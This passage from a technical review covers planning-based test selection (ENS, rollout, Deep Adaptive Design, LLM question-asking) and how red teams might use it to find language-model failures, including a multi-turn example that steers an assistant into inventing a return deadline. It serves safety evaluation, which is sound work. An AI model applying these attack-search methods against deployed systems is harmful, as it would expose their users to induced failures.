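With a budget of 900, ENS found 815 alloys, about 2 per cent more than the greedy policy's 798. It gave up a few finds early on, trailing by three after 300 tests, and gained nearly all of its final lead in the last 200. After 300 tests, an ENS policy with a budget of only 300 had found more than either.

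The drug-screening experiments covered 120 kinds of biological activity. For each kind, the searcher had 500 tests to find active compounds in a pool containing between 200 and 1,488 of them, along with 100,000 compounds presumed inactive. The two columns of results use different molecule encodings for the belief model.

| Policy | Finds with first encoding | Finds with second encoding |
|---|---|---|
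| Classifier trained on a separate random sample | 189 | 134 |
| Greedy | 289 | 255 |
| Two-step lookahead | 297 | 261 |
| ENS | 303 | 276 |

ENS found about 5 per cent more than the greedy policy with one encoding and 8 per cent more with the other. The greedy policy beat the classifier by a much larger margin, even though the classifier had been trained on about 5,000 labelled compounds before it chose its 500. In these searches, learning from results along the way helped far more than looking ahead.

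ENS again started slowly, trailing two-step lookahead during the early exploration. It switched to collecting likely compounds around the 200th test and was clearly ahead by the end.

ENS's lead over two-step lookahead can be much larger when the hits form separate groups. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this with 500 random points in a square, where the hits were the points near the centre or a corner. Each search began at the centre and lasted 200 tests. Two-step lookahead collected the hits in the middle and almost never reached a corner. ENS first explored the edge of the central group and some of the corners, leaving many of the likely central points until later. It finished with about 40 more hits, out of about 200 in the whole square, though the problem was designed to show this behaviour.

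The belief model in all these experiments was a *nearest-neighbour* model, which predicts a candidate's result from the results of the most similar items. A new result can change the probabilities of only a few candidates, so ENS doesn't have to recalculate the rest. The program also skips candidates that cannot achieve the highest score. On the drug data, it skipped more than 98 per cent of candidates at each step.

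### Rollout: simulating the rest of the campaign

Bayesian optimisation has the same planning problem. *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (2021) treats active search as a form of Bayesian optimisation in which each result is yes or no and every find counts towards the total. A common approach to lookahead in Bayesian optimisation is *rollout*, which simulates the next several tests:

1. Take a candidate for the next test and draw a possible result for it from the belief model.
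2. Update a copy of the belief model as if that result were real.
3. Let a simple rule, such as expected improvement, choose the following test, and draw a result for that one too.
4. Continue for a set number of tests, called the *horizon*, and add up the gains.
5. Repeat the simulation many times and take the average as the candidate's score.

The policy then runs the candidate with the highest score. Unlike the "simulations" in *PROBELLM*, these send nothing to the target model.

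ENS and rollout simplify the future in different ways. ENS assumes the best possible list of later tests but ignores how the result of one would affect the others. Rollout takes each simulated result into account when choosing the next test, but it uses a simple rule to choose.

Lee, Eriksson and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Rollout Strategies for Bayesian Optimization*, explain why rollout should not do worse than the simple rule it simulates. The rule's own next choice is one of the candidates, so rollout departs from it only when another candidate has a higher expected total. The guarantee holds on average, and it requires a correct belief model and a rule that always makes the same choice given the same history.

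Rollout needs a lot of simulation. For a six-step horizon, Lee, Eriksson and their co-authors used 1,200 simulated futures to score one candidate. Earlier programs with horizons of up to five steps took hours on small test problems. Their method spread the random draws more evenly and corrected the averages with quantities whose exact values are known. With an eight-step horizon, this cut the error by a factor of about 25, a reduction that would otherwise have required about 625 times as many draws.

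Whether looking ahead helped depended on the shape of the function. It helped on two functions with many peaks and valleys, where a greedy search can settle in the wrong place, and made no clear difference on a third. On a simple bowl-shaped function, expected improvement found the answer within ten steps and longer horizons did worse.

They also tried a version that needs less computation because it considers only the next choices of a few simple rules. At each step, the program simulates each rule and follows the one with the best expected total. On four test functions, this did about as well as the best single rule or better, and the tester didn't need to know in advance which rule that was. A red team could similarly switch between greedy choice, UCB and other rules during a campaign.

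A planner can also search for the best choice at each future step instead of following a simple rule. In *Efficient Nonmyopic Bayesian Optimization via One-Shot Multi-Step Trees*, Jiang, Karrer and colleagues (2020) did this by keeping only a few possible results for each simulated test. They also adapted ENS to Bayesian optimisation by treating all tests after the next one as a batch. The table shows average scores over nine difficult test functions, where the score is how far the search moved from the best starting value towards the true optimum, as a share of the total distance.

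| Method | Average score | Seconds to choose a test |
|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement (greedy) | 0.576 | 1.2 |
| Two-step lookahead | 0.725 | 7.2 |
| Three-step lookahead | 0.747 | 39.5 |
| Four-step lookahead | 0.753 | 197.7 |
| Four steps, with one possible result for each | 0.761 | 17.5 |
| Twelve steps, with the last eleven as a batch | 0.763 | 15.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the first extra step of lookahead. The two approximations did at least as well as four-step lookahead in less than a tenth of the time. The batch version began behind the other methods and overtook them later, as ENS does in active search.

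The gains look larger than those in the alloy and drug searches, but the goal is different. The score depends only on the best value found, which corresponds to peak severity in red-teaming, while ENS maximises the number of failures found. The nine functions were also chosen because they are hard, based on the argument that planning helps most on hard problems.

Looking further ahead can worsen results. *Why Non-myopic Bayesian Optimization is Promising and How Far Should We Look-ahead* (Yue and Al Kontar, 2019) tests rollout on five functions with a similar score. The average was 0.84 for a two-step horizon, 0.81 for three steps, 0.70 for four and 0.67 for five, compared with 0.81 for the greedy rule. Yue and Al Kontar attribute the decline to errors in the belief model, which build up as the simulation goes further. When their program chose a new horizon before each test, usually a short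 one, the average rose to 0.87.

### Training a neural network to imitate ENS

ENS becomes slow when the pool contains millions of candidates. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to make the same choices more quickly. The network receives four numbers for each candidate:

- its probability of being a hit
- the number of tests left, $b$
- the total probability of its $b-1$ nearest untested neighbours
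- its total similarity to those neighbours.

Testing a candidate surrounded by likely hits can lead to more finds later, and testing one in the middle of a dense group can provide information about many others. The number of neighbours falls as the budget runs down, so the network gives less weight to distant possibilities near the end. *Racing the Clock* (2026), which trains robots to search buildings for objects, likewise gives the remaining budget as an input to a policy that learns from an expert's actions.

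The network learned from small artificial search problems on which ENS runs quickly. In each of 50 rounds, the network searched three new problems, and ENS supplied the choice it would have made at every point the network reached. The network then trained on all the examples collected so far. This method, called DAgger, teaches the network what to do after its own mistakes, which would not appear in examples taken only from ENS's searches.

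In a simple demonstration, the trained network could choose from ten candidates with a 0.9 chance each of being a hit, 30 with a 0.3 chance, 100 with a 0.1 chance, and some scattered ones. With ten tests left, it chose from the group of ten. As the budget grew to 33 and then 100 tests, it moved to the larger groups.

The table shows the average number of hits in 100 tests on real data. ENS was too slow to run on the two largest pools.

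| Search | Greedy | ENS | Neural network | Network's gain over greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease hotspots | 48.2 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 19% |
| Clothing of three kinds | 51.7 | 88.2 | 85.7 | 66% |
| Metallic glass | 88.8 | 91.1 | 89.9 | 1% |
| Drugs (100,000 molecules) | 80.7 | 86.8 | 85.3 | 6% |
| Molecules with high design scores | 11.2 | – | 15.5 | 38% |
| Drugs (6.7 million molecules) | 36.9 | – | 39.8 | 8% |

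The network kept most of ENS's advantage. In the largest search, it took about 37 minutes to choose each test, while Nguyen and colleagues estimate that ENS would have needed about ten hours. For an ordinary red-teaming pool of a few thousand prompts, ENS itself should be fast enough.

The gains vary widely. The clothing search had three kinds of hits but began with only one known hit, so a policy that stayed close to it could miss the other two kinds. In the search for metallic glass, there was again little room to improve on the greedy policy.

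The same experiments also compared planning with exploration that ignores the budget. One alternative was a form of UCB that adds a bonus for uncertainty, giving each candidate the score

$$p + \beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy's results were identical to the greedy policy's in all six searches. For a yes-or-no result, this bonus depends only on $p$, and at that setting, ranking candidates by score gives the same order as ranking them by probability unless some candidate is almost certain to be a hit. With $\beta = 1$, the policy found fewer hits than the greedy one in four searches and the same number in two.

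Another alternative ran ten random tests before switching to greedy choice. It found about two more hits than the greedy policy in the disease search but fewer in the other five. ENS improved on the greedy policy in all four searches where it could run. These results support the idea that exploration helps when it targets tests whose results can guide many later ones.

### What would a red team need to use ENS?

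A red team needs a pool of candidate tests. An attacker model could write several thousand before the campaign begins, or add new ones as it goes. The pool has to include many variants of each idea, because ENS values a discovery by the number of good tests it leads to. If the pool has only one prompt for each weakness, finding a weakness won't lead to any more good tests.

The red team also needs embeddings that place prompts close together when the target model tends to fail on both. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, provide some evidence that ordinary text embeddings can do this. They sent 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark to two small language models, five times each, and identified the prompts that had produced no failures. They then collected 150 new responses to each prompt. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 790 (16 per cent)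 of the 4,923 apparently safe prompts produced at least one failure in the new responses.

The first five responses helped predict which prompts these would be. Broadwater and Broadwater ranked each apparently safe prompt by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that had already produced failures. For Qwen, the top tenth of the ranking contained 2.31 times as many hidden failures as a random tenth. For Gemma 3n E4B, the figure was 1.82. A nearest-neighbour belief model relies on this kind of local pattern. The evidence is weaker for Gemma, where choosing the longest prompts gave a factor of 1.64.

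A red team would also have to drop the usual assumption in active search that one test shows whether a candidate is a hit, because a language model's responses are random. It could allow repeated tests of the same prompt and calculate the probability of failure on each test from the responses so far.

Finally, the probabilities have to be *calibrated*, so that about 20 per cent of the tests with a predicted chance of 0.2 produce failures. A greedy policy doesn't need calibration, because it uses only the order of the probabilities. ENS adds probabilities and compares the totals, so both their values and the amount they change after a result must be accurate. In the worked example, B is the better choice with three tests left only if a failure there raises its neighbours' chances above 0.6. If the belief model predicts 0.8 but the true figure is 0.5, ENS will choose B when A would have been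 better.

Broadwater and Broadwater warn that the scores from their main prediction model are not calibrated and should be used only for ranking. Their automated judge also agreed with a human on only 80 per cent of 200 responses, so the models may have partly learned the judge's biases. A red team could check calibration by grouping completed tests by their predicted chance of failure and comparing each group's average prediction with its actual failure rate. It should separately check tests run soon after a similar prompt produced a failure, because ENS depends most on those predictions.

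*ProEval* already has most of these parts, but its selection rules are greedy. Its Gaussian process treats yes-or-no results as continuous scores, which simplifies the calculations but does not guarantee calibrated probabilities.

As of December 2026, no published work appears to compare ENS, or a similar whole-budget rule, with greedy choice in a search for language-model failures. Recent work on language models uses the term "active search" for other problems. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) uses it for finding one correct answer using the fewest resources, so the search stops at its first success. *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (2026) applies active search with a fixed budget to scientific discovery.

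The direct experiment proposed earlier, which changes only the selection rule, would need no new language-model queries. Researchers could hide stored benchmark results, such as those from *ProEval*'s experiments with 16 models and nine benchmarks, and use ENS and a greedy policy to select which results to reveal, one at a time.

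## Can a planning policy be learned before the campaign starts?

ENS and rollout plan during the campaign, recalculating before every test. A tester can instead do most of the computation beforehand, by simulating many campaigns and training a neural network to choose tests that improve the results of the whole campaign. In the real campaign, the network uses the history to pick the next test almost instantly. Nguyen and colleagues trained their network to imitate ENS, but the methods below don't need a planner to imitate.

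Most methods for learning a planning policy before the campaign starts come from Bayesian experimental design, where the usual aim is to gain information. A red team that wants to find failures has a different goal.

### Expected information gain

The customer-service assistant from the earlier example is again missing a policy document, but now there are eight documents, each equally likely to be the missing one. The assistant always invents an answer when asked about the missing document and always answers correctly about the other seven. A test is one conversation, which can include questions about several documents, and it counts as a failure if the assistant invents anything.

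Let $\theta$ stand for the missing document. The tester's uncertainty about it is the *entropy*

$$H[p(\theta)] = -\sum_\theta p(\theta)\log_2 p(\theta),$$

which is 3 bits for eight equally likely documents, 2 bits for four, and zero once the tester knows the answer. The expected information gain of a test $x$ is the average drop in entropy that its result $y$ will bring:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H[p(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[p(\theta \mid x, y)]\big].$$

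A conversation about four of the eight documents leaves four possibilities whatever happens, so it gains 1 bit. A conversation about one document has a one-in-eight chance of settling the question, which gains 3 bits. Otherwise seven documents remain and the gain is 0.19 bits, so the average gain is 0.54 bits.

| Documents covered | Chance of a failure | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.54 bits |
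| 2 | 25% | 0.81 bits |
| 4 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 8 | 100% | 0 bits |

A tester who wants as many failures as possible would ask about all eight documents every time. Ten tests would produce ten failures, but the tester would still not know which document to repair. A tester who wants to learn the most would ask about four documents, then two of the four still in question, then one of the last two. These three tests identify the missing document and produce 1.5 failures on average. After that, any question about that document would cause a failure but reveal nothing new, so a tester who wants only information has no reason to ask another.

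The same quantity has a second form, which is often easier to calculate:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H[p(y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[p(y \mid \theta, x)]\big].$$

The gain is the uncertainty about the result minus the uncertainty that would remain if the tester already knew $\theta$. An ordinary question might have a 0.3 chance of causing a failure whichever document is missing. Its result has 0.88 bits of uncertainty, but knowing which document is missing would not reduce that, so the gain is 0.88 − 0.88 = 0. A rule that chose tests only by how uncertain their results are would waste tests on such questions.

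Rainforth and colleagues note that $\theta$ can be almost any quantity of interest, including future predictions. A red team could define $\theta$ as the weak family of questions, the overall failure rate or the results of all the untested prompts. An objective that counts failures already rewards gathering information, but only as far as it leads to more failures. Information is a sensible goal in itself when the tester wants a diagnosis or an estimate.

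### Deep Adaptive Design

Exact planning for information is at least as hard as exact planning for failures. The direct calculation nests one average inside another for every future test. According to *Optimizing Sequential Experimental Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Blau, Bonilla and colleagues, 2022), its error shrinks only in proportion to $n^{-1/(N+1)}$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $N$ is the number of tests. Halving the error in a ten-test campaign would take about 2,000 times as many samples.

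Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Design*, avoid the nesting because information adds up. If the entropy falls from 3 bits to 2, then 1, then 0, the total gain is 3 bits, and we can calculate it from the first and last values alone. They prove that the expected total for a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathcal{I}_N(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(h_N \mid \theta, \pi) - \log p(h_N \mid \pi)\big].$$

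Here $p(h_N \mid \theta, \pi)$ is the probability of the complete history if $\theta$ is the truth, and $p(h_N \mid \pi)$ is the average of that probability over all possible values of $\theta$. A campaign is informative if its results are much more probable under the truth than under a typical alternative.

The training procedure repeats four steps:

1. Draw a truth $\theta_0$ from the tester's prior beliefs, such as "document 3 is missing".
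2. Let the network choose a test, draw a result from the likelihood, add both to the history, and continue until the budget runs out.
3. Score the complete history by how clearly it singles out $\theta_0$.
4. Adjust the network's weights to raise the average score.

The score in step 3 still involves an average over all possible truths. Foster and colleagues estimate it by drawing $L$ alternatives, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_L$, from the same prior. The result is *sequential prior contrastive estimation*, or sPCE:

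$$\mathrm{sPCE}(\pi, L) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(h_N\mid\theta_0,\pi)}{\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} p(h_N\mid\theta_\ell,\pi)}\right].$$

Suppose document 3 is missing and the seven alternatives happen to be the seven other documents. If the history fits only document 3, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1/8, so the score is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If the history also fits document 5, the denominator is 2/8 and the score is 2 bits.

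The score cannot exceed $\log(L+1)$, because the sum in the denominator always includes the true $\theta_0$. A training run with too few alternatives therefore cannot distinguish a good policy from an excellent one. The papers use natural logarithms and measure information in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. A score of 10 nats requires at least 22,000 alternatives. On average, sPCE is never higher than the true information gain, and the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/L$. Leaving $\theta_0$ out of the denominator gives an upper bound, so the two versions bracket the true value.

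Foster and colleagues compared the trained network with a fixed list and with greedy methods that maximise the information from the next test. The table gives the information gained, in nats. The values in the first two rows are lower bounds.

| What the experiment measures | Tests | Fixed list | Greedy | Deep Adaptive Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of two hidden signal sources | 30 | 8.84 | 8.78 | 10.93 |
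| A person's preference for money now or later | 20 | 2.52 | 4.45 | 5.02 |
| Rate at which an infection spreads | 4 | 2.02 | 2.08 | 2.11 |

In the first experiment, the network gained about two nats more information than the greedy method, enough to narrow the possibilities by a further factor of about seven. It searched in a spiral until it detected a strong signal, then took several measurements close together. In the third experiment, the two methods differed by only about one standard error.

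Lookahead explains only part of these gaps. The greedy methods also had to approximate the tester's updated beliefs after every test, and a poor approximation leads to poor choices. Foster and colleagues therefore added a problem small enough to calculate the greedy choices exactly, in which the tester has two measurements to locate one source on a line. The greedy policy measures first at the centre, where the source is most likely to be, and then has to guess which side to try. The trained network starts to the left of the centre and always makes its second measurement further right. Its first measurement is less informative than the greedy one, but its two measurements together provide more information. The greedy choices were exact here, so this advantage comes from planning.

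The network was also faster during the experiment, choosing all 30 measurements in 0.05 seconds, while the greedy method took about two and a half hours, or five minutes per measurement. This speed matters more in a survey, where a person is waiting for the next question, than in a red-teaming campaign where each test is a long agent run.

Deep Adaptive Design requires three things that red-teaming does not easily provide: a formula for the likelihood, results that do not depend on earlier tests once $\theta$ is known, and tests that vary continuously, so that training can adjust them by small amounts. Prompts are discrete pieces of text and do not vary in this way.

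### Learning by reinforcement

Blau and colleagues treat the campaign as a reinforcement-learning problem, which removes the need for continuous tests. The network tries different tests in simulation and receives a reward after each one. It learns from these rewards alone, so training doesn't require calculating how a small change in a test would alter its result.

The reward for test $t$ is its own contribution to the sPCE score:

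$$r_t = \log\left[\frac{S_{t-1}}{S_t}\; p(y_t \mid \theta_0, x_t)\right].$$

$S_t$ is the sum of the probabilities of the results up to test $t$ under the truth and each of the $L$ alternatives. In the eight-document example, every probability starts at 1, so $S_0 = 8$. After a conversation about four documents, four probabilities are still 1 and the rest are 0, so $S_1 = 4$. The result had probability 1 given the truth, so the reward is $\log_2 (8/4 \times 1) = 1$ bit. The rewards over a campaign add up to its score, so maximising their sum maximises the total information.

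Rewarding every test also made training more effective. In the search for two sources, the full method gained 11.7 nats, compared with 9.8 for a version that received the same total reward all at the end.

| Problem | Tests | Greedy | Deep Adaptive Design | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden sources | 30 | 7.77 | 10.97 | 11.73 |
| Consumer preferences | 10 | 9.55 | 10.77 | 13.97 |
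| Predators and prey (discrete tests) | 10 | 4.52 | – | 4.46 |

All these figures are lower bounds. In the first problem, the upper bounds clearly separate the greedy method from both trained policies, but do not separate the trained policies from each other. In the second, the greedy method's upper bound is 24.4, so its true gain could be higher than that of reinforcement learning.

The third problem most resembles choosing prompts from a pool. The experimenter sets the starting number of prey and counts how many the predators eat in a day. On this problem, the trained policy did no better than the greedy methods. Blau and colleagues suggest that the greedy methods may have benefited from calculating beliefs explicitly after each test, while the network had to learn to summarise the history. Alternatively, planning may have offered little benefit in this problem. The best possible score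 is unknown, so the result cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Training without a likelihood formula

In *implicit Deep Adaptive Design*, "implicit" refers to a missing likelihood formula, not to failures that nobody can list in advance. Ivanova, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design*, need only a simulator that produces results for a given $\theta$ and test. They train a second network, the *critic*, to rate how well a history fits each possible truth. Its ratings take the place of the probabilities in the sPCE formula:

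$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{U(h_N,\theta_0)}}{\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} e^{U(h_N,\theta_\ell)}}\right].$$

$U(h_N,\theta)$ is the critic's rating. Training adjusts the critic and the policy together to raise the score, which has the same ceiling of $\log(L+1)$. The score is a lower bound on the information gained even when the critic is poor, but a poor critic guides the policy less well.

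Doing without the formula made little difference in the search for two hidden sources. With ten measurements, the implicit method gained 7.75 nats and ordinary Deep Adaptive Design gained 7.97. The best fixed list gained 5.55, random measurements 4.79, and a greedy method 4.64. Ivanova and colleagues attribute the greedy method's poor result to a bad approximation of the updated beliefs, so the comparison with it is weak evidence for lookahead.

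In a simulated epidemic with no usable likelihood formula, the implicit method gained 3.92 nats of information from five measurements, compared with 3.75 for the best fixed list. The method also works when a result depends on earlier tests, as happens within a conversation. But it still requires continuous tests and a simulator that can calculate how a small change in a test affects the result.

*Policy-Based Bayesian Experimental Design for Non-Differentiable Implicit Models* (Lim, Novoseller and colleagues, 2022) combines the critic with reinforcement learning. Its method, RL-DAD, needs only a black-box simulator that accepts a test and returns a result. After each test, the policy's reward is the increase in the critic's score. On three benchmarks, RL-DAD performed nearly as well as methods that require more knowledge of the simulator.

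| Method | Likelihood formula | Gradients through the simulation | Results can depend on earlier tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Adaptive Design | Needed | Needed | No |
| Reinforcement learning with sPCE | Needed | Not needed | No |
| Implicit Deep Adaptive Design | Not needed | Needed | Yes |
| RL-DAD | Not needed | Not needed | Yes |

### Choosing questions with a language model

All these experiments had a small set of numerical unknowns and a scientific model of the results. In Twenty Questions, where a player must identify a hidden animal, person or object with yes-or-no questions, both the possible answers and the possible questions are open-ended. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use a language model to supply the missing probabilities. Their system works greedily, one question at a time:

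1. The model lists possible answers to the game and discards any that conflict with the replies so far.
2. It proposes several questions.
3. For each question and each remaining possibility, it estimates the probability of "yes" and "no".
4. The system calculates the expected information gain of every question from these estimates and asks the best one.

In their example, the player knows that a hidden person is male and was born in the twentieth century. The answer to "Is this person European?" has 0.97 bits of uncertainty, of which 0.17 would remain if the player knew who the person was, so the information gain is 0.80 bits. The answer to whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has 0.89 bits of uncertainty, but 0.88 would remain, so the player would learn almost nothing by asking.

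The table gives the percentage of games that GPT-4o, by now an old model, won under each method. Each category had 100 games.

| How the system chose the question | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model asked directly for a question | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Model picked from BED-LLM's candidate questions | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| Most even split of the possibilities | 83 | 63 | 40 |
| Expected information gain | 93 | 86 | 64 |
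| The same, without discarding conflicting possibilities | 25 | 52 | 19 |

The calculation chose better questions than the language model did from the same candidates, but only when the belief model was consistent with earlier replies. Without the check in step 1, the success rate on animals fell from 93 to 25 per cent, lower than when the language model was just asked for a question, because it often suggested possibilities that earlier replies had ruled out. A red team that uses a language model to guess a target's weaknesses could have the same problem. The target's responses also vary randomly, so one acceptable response is not enough to rule out a suspected weakness.

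### Training the language model to ask

BED-LLM repeats its calculation before every question. Kriz and colleagues move it into training. Their system, AR-BED (October 2026), uses reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Gemma-4-E4B, to reason about the history and then ask one question. As in Deep Adaptive Design, the calculation needs a prior and a likelihood:

- The prior consists of 200 animals, which start out equally likely.
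- A larger model, GPT-5, supplies the likelihood by estimating the probability of "yes", "no" and "maybe" for every animal and question. The system stores these estimates and reuses them.

Training starts from 1,200 partly played games. The small model proposes eight questions for each, and the reward is the expected information gain under this separate belief model. Averaging over all possible animals and replies, rather than rewarding the information from one simulated reply, raised the share of animal games that the trained model solved from 34.0 to 43.3 per cent.

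The same model solved 40.7 per cent of games about plants, a category it had not trained on. These rates are not comparable with the 93 per cent for GPT-4o, because the underlying models and the games differ. In Kriz and colleagues' own comparison, AR-BED solved more games than BED-LLM in most categories. It was also 61 times faster, taking 38.9 seconds per game compared with 2,376 for BED-LLM.

Training a model on games of Twenty Questions about diseases also seemed to help it question simulated patients. Diagnostic accuracy rose from 90.5 to 94.7 per cent on skin conditions absent from the training list, and from 84.8 to 90.2 per cent in specialties outside the training set. These gains are uncertain because the standard errors are two to four points.

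The prior strongly affected performance. Kriz and colleagues trained one model with 100 varied animals and another with 100 mammals, then asked both to identify animals of every kind. The model trained on varied animals solved 41.3 per cent of games, and the mammals-only model solved 16.7 per cent. If every possibility is a mammal, asking "Is it a mammal?" gives no information, so training never rewards one of the best opening questions. The mammals-only model did worse even when the hidden animal was a mammal.

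### One step or several?

Kriz and colleagues also trained models with rewards that counted the information gained from the next two or three questions. They first tried this on a task built to require lookahead. Each patient has one of 32 diseases. There are 24 disease tests in three groups of eight, and only one group works for each patient. A further test reveals which group works, but its immediate information gain about the disease is zero.

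| Tests used | Correct diagnoses, one-step reward | Correct diagnoses, two-step reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 21.9% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 30.2% | 75.0% |

The model with the two-step reward learned to start with the test that reveals which group works. It was behind after one test but far ahead after five. Each figure comes from a single training run, so we don't know how reliably the method finds this strategy. Still, a gap of 45 points is hard to explain by chance.

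The gains were much smaller in ordinary Twenty Questions. Starting from the same 180 positions, the two-step model gained 0.012 nats more per question than the one-step model over the next three questions. The one-step model averaged about 0.33 nats per question in complete games, so this is an improvement of a few per cent. The three-step model gained 0.008 nats more than the one-step model, so planning beyond two steps did not help further. In another experiment, multi-step models were better at predicting properties of the hidden object after five questions, but the advantage disappeared by the twentieth.

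The best question sometimes depended on how many questions ahead the player planned. In simulated games with GPT-5, the question with the highest immediate gain was also the best over the next several questions only 20 to 40 per cent of the time near the start, and 60 to 70 per cent later. Choosing the opening question for its value over three questions left 18.0 possible animals instead of 20.3. Planning helps little in Twenty Questions because a player can often find a question that splits the possibilities fairly evenly, which is useful both immediately and later. In the disease task, by contrast, the tester had to give up immediate information to make later tests useful.

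A red-teaming campaign could resemble either game. If many prompts reveal something about several weaknesses at once, choosing tests greedily may work almost as well as planning ahead. A multi-step reward is more useful if the informative tests make sense only after the tester has learned something else, such as which tools an agent can use.

### What could simulate a campaign?

Every method in this section trains a policy on simulated results before applying it to the real system. A red team would therefore need a way to simulate plausible failures for a target model that nobody has tested yet.

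One candidate is a language model that judges hypothetical cases, as GPT-5 did for AR-BED. The hypotheses would be possible weaknesses in the target model, and the language model would estimate how likely the target is to fail on each prompt if it had a given weakness. GPT-5 has a lot of information about animals, but its guesses about a new model's failures could be badly wrong.

The other is a proposal to use logged results from earlier models. Suppose a company has run the same 5,000 prompts on many models and recorded how often each prompt caused a failure. Training could then work like this:

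1. Pick an earlier model at random and hide its results.
2. Let the policy choose a prompt, and draw a failure or an acceptable response at the recorded rate.
3. Add the result to the history and continue until the simulated budget runs out.
4. Reward the policy for every failure, or for the information it gained.

Reinforcement learning needs no likelihood formula or list of weaknesses if the reward is the number of failures. If the reward is instead information about which earlier model the target resembles, the recorded rates supply the likelihood, and Blau and colleagues' method applies directly. The rates need smoothing, because a prompt with no failures in five responses would otherwise get a failure probability of zero, and a single failure by the target would then rule out that earlier model. The Beta calculation used earlier gives an estimate of one in seven. RL-DAD would suit a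 simulator that produces whole conversations, where nobody can write down the probability of each one.

The number of earlier models limits what the policy can learn. *ProEval*'s experiments covered 16 models. Identifying one of 16 equally likely models takes only 4 bits of information, so four well-chosen tests could be enough in a noiseless simulation. The policy would then treat the rest of the target's behaviour as known. But a real target is a new model, so its failures may match none of the 16. The company could create more varied training cases by combining results from different models, but it would have to guess which combinations are realistic.

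The mammals-only experiment points to a similar risk in red-teaming. If every earlier model handled a family of prompts safely, those prompts would never produce a reward in simulation, and the policy would learn to avoid them. A new model that fails only on those prompts could then pass the whole campaign. Methods such as Step-DAD, which refine a trained policy with results from the campaign in progress, can correct some errors, but only if the campaign runs tests that reveal them.

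The logs also need to contain results for the same prompts on every model. Systems such as CART write new prompts for each target, so a prompt in their logs may have results for only one model. If the same judge scored all the logs, the policy will learn to find that judge's mistakes as well as real failures.

Training takes a lot of computation, so this approach best suits a company that tests each new model with a similar pool of prompts and budget. A single campaign could use ENS, which needs no advance training. To compare the two, a company could train a policy on its older models and add it to the replay experiment proposed earlier for ENS and greedy choice, using the hidden results of its newest model.

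## Does planning ahead help within a single conversation?

Planning ahead probably helps within a conversation, because an early message can make a later failure more likely even if it doesn't cause one itself. The most direct evidence is *Value Probes* (October 2026), in which Jao and Lampinen raised the judge's highest score in an average audit by roughly half. About two-thirds of that gain came from exploring more branches of each conversation. Their experiments do not show how much of the rest came from looking ahead.

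### Delayed reward

The Bellman equation applies to a conversation as well as to a campaign. The state is the dialogue so far, and the choice is the next user message. *There are Levels to It* (2025) sets up red-teaming in the same way, but adds that the model writing the user's messages chooses them one token at a time and gets feedback only after a whole message.

Suppose the customer-service assistant tends to mix up two orders when a customer has described both, and then invents a return deadline. A tester can send three messages, and the judge scores each reply 1 if it contains an invented policy and 0 otherwise. The tester could ask three simple questions, each with an independent 0.2 chance of causing a failure. Alternatively, the tester could describe one order in the first message and the other in the second, then ask about the deadline in the third.

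| Conversation | Expected score, turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Chance of a failure | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three simple questions | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 49% | 0.54 |
| Two descriptions, then the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% | 0.65 |

A greedy tester asks a simple question every time, because a simple question has an immediate value of 0.2 and a description has 0. A planner starts with a description. After the second description nothing has gone wrong yet, but the conversation is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

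The last column uses the discount of 0.9 per turn from *Value Probes*. With a discount below about 0.77, the planner would ask simple questions too.

### A precedent from aviation

Engineers met the same delayed reward when they tested ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched for failures in prototypes of the system, defined as near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search program controlled the random events in a simulator, such as the turns and climbs that pilots make before they receive any advice.

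Almost any safety system fails if the circumstances are contrived enough, so the aim was to find the *most likely* path to a failure. The reward at each step was

$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the encounter ends in a near-collision} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

- $s$ is the state of the simulation and $x$ is the random event that the program chooses.
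- $R_E$ is a fixed reward for finding a failure.
- $d$ is the *miss distance*, the distance between the aircraft at their closest point.
- $p(x \mid s)$ is the probability density of that event in a statistical model of real flights.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so among paths that end in a failure, the most likely one has the highest total. The miss distance helps the program before it has found any failure, because a pass at 600 feet is a more promising start than one at 5,000 feet.

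The program used Monte Carlo tree search. Each branch of the tree was a sequence of events within one encounter, while the tree of Huang and colleagues in *PROBELLM* links separate questions. Each run had three steps:

1. Follow the known branches from the start of the encounter, choosing events by their average total reward so far plus a UCB bonus for events that the program has rarely tried.
2. On reaching a point that is not yet in the tree, add it and let the rest of the encounter unfold at random.
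3. Add up the rewards and update the averages along the path.

The program returned the path with the highest total. It had no access to the simulator's internal state, so it went back to an earlier point by replaying the same random-number seeds.

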